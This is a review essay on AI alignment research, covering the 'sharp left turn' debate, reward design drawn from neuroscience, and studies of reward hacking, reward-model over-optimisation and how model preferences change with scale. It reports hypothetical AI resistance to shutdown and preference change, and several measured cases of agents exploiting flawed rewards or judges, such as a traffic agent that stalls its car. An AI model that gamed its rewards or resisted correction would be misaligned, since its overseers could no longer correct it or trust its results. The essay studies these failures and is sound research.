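Soares concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that an AI system's skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its good behaviour will. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so training pulls a system toward general competence, whatever its goal, but nothing comparable pulls it toward the goal its developers intend. He imagines a company that trains a system in many games to follow instructions and let its operators remove it. The system then becomes far more capable, in what he calls a "sharp left turn". It keeps its reasoning skills but begins to resist shutdown, because it can achieve very little once switched off.

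Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, makes a related point in a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's review of the dispute. Failed predictions correct false beliefs, but they don't correct a goal that matched the developers' wishes in every training case and differs from them elsewhere. This asymmetry is real, but developers can also correct goals by changing the training when they see behaviour they don't like, whereas natural selection could act only through births and deaths. Soares accepts that people have this advantage over evolution but doubts that current methods use it enough.

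Pope objects that human history isn't an example of the failure Soares describes, because evolution didn't train people in the ancestral environment and then move them to the modern one. Each person starts learning afresh, and rewards shape their behaviour throughout life. A modern child who loves ice cream has tasted it and found it rewarding, which no ancestral child ever did. On this view, ancestral and modern people are separate "training runs", and they unsurprisingly want different things because their experiences differ.

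Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's mistake only if they built a learner whose internal rewards made no reference to what the developers wanted, gave it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that designed it, and then left it unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps, where other carmakers would learn little from the resulting explosions.

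This is a strong objection to using sugar as evidence about a finished language model, which receives no reward from the new things it encounters. The objection is weaker for a system that keeps learning from a fixed reward signal after release, because that system could discover new sources of reward, as humans did with ice cream.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, makes two replies. The first is that developers also keep training new systems on new data with new methods, so it is hardly reassuring if each training run can end in different goals. The second is that if people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, everyone would have counted that as a hopeful sign for AI, so the fact that they don't must count as a bad one. Pope answered that features peculiar to evolution made the human outcome almost certain, so it is almost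 no evidence about minds in general.

Mowshowitz is right that human goals are evidence, but Pope could still be right that they are extremely weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that trained minds have a general tendency to drift away from their makers' aims, and that this tendency would make the human outcome certain. If evolution's peculiarities would have made that outcome 98% likely even without the tendency, observing it raises the 50% only to 50.5%. If they would have made it only 10% likely, the figure rises to 91%.

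The numbers are invented, but Pope seems closer to right about how surprising the human outcome is. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour a desire for it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before post-training begins.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a better comparison is still worrying. He imagines a designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, where they behave as she hoped, and then leaves. When she returns today, she finds them eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The genome corresponds to an AI system's code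 and a person's lifetime to its training, so Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't refute the comparison.

People surprised Ev because their discoveries kept changing their options. Byrnes thinks such progress requires the ability to produce ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them without limit. When he wrote the review, he thought publicly available models lacked the full combination of these abilities. He was mainly concerned with fields such as law and military strategy, where nothing can check an idea as reliably as a computer can check a mathematical proof.

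Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, reverse Soares's claim. They argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities because it is usually easier to learn what people want than how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. A model could likewise learn people's preferences about things it can't yet do.

Byrnes accepts this but questions whether a model that has learned those preferences will still act on them after a long series of discoveries has changed how it understands the world. He traces much of the disagreement to how closely people will supervise AI. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch, test and retrain a system. If they check each step, they can catch many unwanted ways of satisfying a goal before these do much harm. Byrnes expects future systems to work with much less supervision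 than this, and leans toward pessimism.

The second prediction is therefore most worrying for systems that keep learning and work for long periods on their own. It requires only that a drive stay the same while the means of satisfying it change, so it does not depend on a comparison with chimpanzees or any claim about the size of the cortex.

### Whether good goals need separate work

Byrnes cares most about the third prediction. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises his view that all human motives, including kindness, rest on the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, greater intelligence would not make an AI system with only the equivalent of a cortex kind, and its developers would have to design its drives as well. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers who apply neuroscience to AI study how the brain learns, but almost none study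 what it rewards. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees that neuroscience has most to offer AI alignment in the study of these rewards.

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Byrnes wants researchers to work out which inborn drives underlie human social and moral intuitions, "make some edits", and install the result in AI. The edits matter because humans also have inborn drives for rank and revenge. A rough copy of the human social circuits might not be good enough, since prairie voles and meadow voles have much the same social circuits but treat their mates very differently.

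The reward would also have to depend on the right things. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible actions and their effects on the world. A system trained with such rewards might learn to cooperate, or only to look cooperative while someone is watching, since both can earn the same reward. He thinks the human brain relies heavily on another kind of reward. Curiosity is a simple example, because whether something is new depends on what the learner already knows as well as what it does.

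It is also hard to attach a reward to kindness or harm, because nobody can say in advance which parts of a freshly trained network will represent them. Brains solve the same problem for hawks and snakes with inborn detectors. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) reports a proof of concept for something similar in AI. Its system can learn from any type of data, yet designers can specify some high-level concepts beforehand and detect them in the trained network. The paper suggests that a human drive for social acceptance could be inborn in this way, although children might also learn it by noticing that friendly faces come with food.

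Chen and Macosko attribute the problem to "architectural under-specification". A brain balances many drives, whereas developers typically train a powerful general model and then add a comparatively simple objective. They note that RLHF often lowers scores on some technical tests even as people rate the model as safer and more useful, which they take as a sign that RLHF is an afterthought. A richer objective might well help, since one drive can restrain another, but what the drives favour matters more than how many there are. Having many drives didn't protect people from sugar, and a rat's many drives don't include any concern for people.

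Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, are more hopeful because they think the foundation of human values may be simple. They informally divide those values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change, and use Panksepp's seven systems for the mammalian part. Much of the apparent complexity of human values would then come from cognition and history, and nobody would need to program it in.

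Their proposal is for AI that learns what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to start with some assumptions, and poor ones could be dangerous. A household robot that knows only that meat is nutritious might cook the family's pet. If it started by assuming that people become attached to their companions, as other mammals do, it would need fewer examples to learn that the pet is not food.

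Sarma and Hay also suggest that shared values could make human conflicts easier to settle. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian food for the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. But two people who share a value can't always both satisfy it. Rivals for the same job, or countries that claim the same river, may be in conflict because they want the same thing.

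The proposal also depends on Panksepp's theory that each of the emotions he identified has its own circuit, which LeDoux and Barrett both deny. If Chen and Macosko are right that there are hundreds of specialised circuits, even the mammalian part of human values may be far from simple. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they leave out such controversies, and they don't claim that mammalian values and human values are the same.

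Their idea is also ambiguous. In some passages the seven systems are a first guess about what people want, and in others they form the core of the AI system's own motivation. The first use is much safer. A system that expects people to feel rage and fear can take those feelings into account without having a RAGE circuit of its own. Even a rough list would be useful, because the system could correct it by observing people.

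## What happens to the preferences of AI models as they are scaled up

Researchers can study how scaling affects an AI system's goals by training systems of different sizes on the same reward, or by asking models of different sizes to choose between outcomes and comparing their answers. Neither method measures goals directly, so "preference" here means only a tendency to choose one thing over another.

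### Larger learners and the same faulty reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AI agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward, which represented what the designer wanted, and at least one flawed substitute, with nine substitutes in all. The agents learned only from the substitutes. In each simulation, the largest neural network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

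In one traffic simulation, a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded the network controlling the car for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

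The true reward fell as networks grew under five of the nine substitute rewards. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a particular network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour in pursuit of the same substitute reward. The true and substitute rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked the correlation would have had little warning.

But making the networks larger did no such harm under the other four substitute rewards. One of them, in the game Riverraid, rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game.

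### Gao's formula for over-optimisation

Pan's group wrote its rewards by hand, whereas language models often learn from a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard to maximize a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then trained a language model to score highly with a proxy and checked how its answers scored with the gold model.

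The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed this formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors lower it as d grows.

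The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gold score therefore peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. The table shows the effect of a lower β, using invented values and α = 1.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.4 | 1.8 |
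| Distance at which the gain is gone | 7.4 | 12.2 |

Enlarging the proxy reward model left α almost unchanged but steadily lowered β, so training could go further before the gold score fell.

Enlarging the language model made much less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers at the start than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from training. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Unlike Pan's agents, the larger model exploited its reward no more than the smaller one did. However, Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and warned that the formula might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

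According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. With those methods, larger models had the advantage because they relied less than smaller ones on simple features such as the length of an answer.

Gao's group found that more comparisons helped, but couldn't find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the gain grows roughly as

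√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, or d² in Gao's formula. The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can do no more than identify the best of those. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, but raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. The rule closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

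In this theory, the limit holds no matter how well a learner uses the comparisons, so a more capable learner would still face it. But the proof assumes that the learner has no other information about which answers are good. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and a larger model may make better use of it.

### Whether the learner or the judge matters more

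Newer experiments have tested larger models against the same judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria it marked as met. The researchers periodically took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected.

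With a weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on the medical questions. The rise was about the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a strong verifier, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even the strong verifier didn't ensure better answers. Judges who had the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, which suggests that the list itself left out important things.

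In creative writing, the effect of using a larger model depended on the kind of judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge chose the better story in each pair, and a 32-billion-parameter reference model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models earned higher ratings for their stories.

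When the judge reasoned in words before its verdict, the largest writer again reached the highest rating, but its rating peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked at about 460, near the end of the run. The reasoning judge had agreed with the reference model more often on stories written by people, so a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how reliable it would remain during training.

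The ratings may not reflect what human readers would think. When another model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those by writers trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance. In one run with the verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

In some settings, larger models exploit rewards less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scale reduced exploitation, though a 32-billion-parameter model still had an exploitation rate of 11.9% under the most favourable conditions. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluates coding agents on visible and hidden tests of the same specification. Weak and strong agents pass nearly all the visible tests, but strong agents do better on the hidden ones. No agent does as well on the hidden tests as on the visible ones. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization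 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found exploitation only above a certain model size.

These results may be mixed because larger models are better both at finding loopholes and at doing the task properly. A good program passes the visible tests as easily as a bad one written to fit them, so a capable coding agent has less need to cheat. But in Pan's traffic simulation, the agent could raise average speed more by keeping its car on the ramp than by merging well. Greater ability is therefore most dangerous when exploiting a loophole is rewarded more than doing the task properly.

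### Whether choices become more consistent

In those experiments, researchers fixed the reward and observed behaviour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked 23 trained language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated questions with the order reversed, because models can favour the first option.

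They then estimated a utility for each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means give 50%, and a difference equal to the combined spread gives about 84%. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers left out when estimating it, the model's choices are consistent with each other.

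More capable models made more consistent choices. The largest models chose in a circle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The utilities of capable models also resembled each other more, perhaps because the models had learned from much of the same text.

Some preferences also changed direction or strength. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but also to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that the second finding doesn't show that present models resist retraining. Their most publicised result was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

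That result depends heavily on how the researchers asked, and a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the same nationalities on a rating scale. Its ratings favoured some nationalities over others when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but it consistently rated the lives as equal when the scale had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model.

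In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested consistency differently. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

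| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent in both conditions, and reasoning made all three more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may benefit from distillation, in which they learn from a larger model's answers. The test is strict because a single small dip fails the series, so these figures don't mean that the models choose at random. It is also lenient, because a model that chose an outcome equally often in all seven versions would pass. Still, the results count against a simple rule that larger models have more consistent preferences.

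Mazeika's method still gives high consistency scores. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-back choices by seven recent models. On this measure, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B was about as consistent as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.6% and 93.4%). The study also found a gap between these measured preferences and what the models did, so consistent answers are weak evidence of a goal that drives behaviour.

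Preferences also shift with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

In a related test, the models ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered the rankings in 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The more capable model was more sensitive to context, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling gives a model one fixed set of values.

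In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five question formats to ask eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Of the variation in preferences between models, 87.6% depended on the format. The study was small, and its main analysis left out three models that gave too few usable answers. Even so, the result suggests that one questionnaire is a poor basis for claims about how preferences change with scale.

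### Systematic and unsystematic errors

Consistent one-letter answers don't guarantee that a model will pursue anything consistently over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they had a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. For each question they collected at least 30 responses and split the error into two parts:

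error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, while a large one has 0.1 for each. The large model has much less total error and less variance, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with the small model's 33%.

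Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Errors were also less systematic on questions that took more reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

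Researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

This is some evidence against the fear that scaling makes a model consistently pursue the wrong goal. But the tasks had correct answers, and the researchers thought the training objective had no serious flaw. Hägele and colleagues worry that with a flawed objective, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. Pan's traffic agent, for example, kept the car on the ramp because its reward favoured doing so. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a larger model would do with a bad reward.

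### Separating size from post-training

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. Its developer may also have changed the training text, the examples of good answers and the reward. Comparing successive releases can therefore show that a preference changed, but not whether scaling caused the change. Mazeika's comparison has the same weakness, because it includes models from several developers.

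Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these differences. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) made this comparison in three families: Qwen 3 from 8 to 235 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion, and Mistral from 12 to 123 billion. It found no systematic link between a model's size and how readily it endorsed limits on rights.

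*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, measuring how closely their answers matched the spread of opinion among people. At every size, the base model, without post-training, matched it more closely than the post-trained model did. Size had a less regular effect. The 8-billion-parameter base model did best, while the 14-billion one did little better than spreading its answers evenly across the options, possibly because it favoured options in certain positions.

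Post-training therefore seems to change the opinions a model expresses, whatever its size. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which were not the same for the two kinds of model. Imitating a population's opinions is also different from having one's own preferences.

*Value Drifts* (2025) examined which stages of post-training shape a model's values. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, largely set the positions that models took on topics such as abortion. Further training on people's preferences between answers barely changed those positions with any of the three methods tested. One of those methods, PPO, uses a reward model, the closest match to a biological drive, but it had less influence on the values the models expressed than copying examples did. The result may be specific to the two popular datasets used, since a dataset can't shift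 a model's values much if the preferred and rejected answers express similar values.

Developers can also change a model's preferences on purpose, which has no close equivalent in natural selection. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios it was not trained on.

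Across these studies, some preferences become more consistent or change in strength as models grow, which doesn't support the prediction that goals stay fixed. The studies show no general trend toward better preferences, and post-training may matter more than size. To test whether it does, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give copies of each the same range of post-training, and compare their actions as well as their answers.
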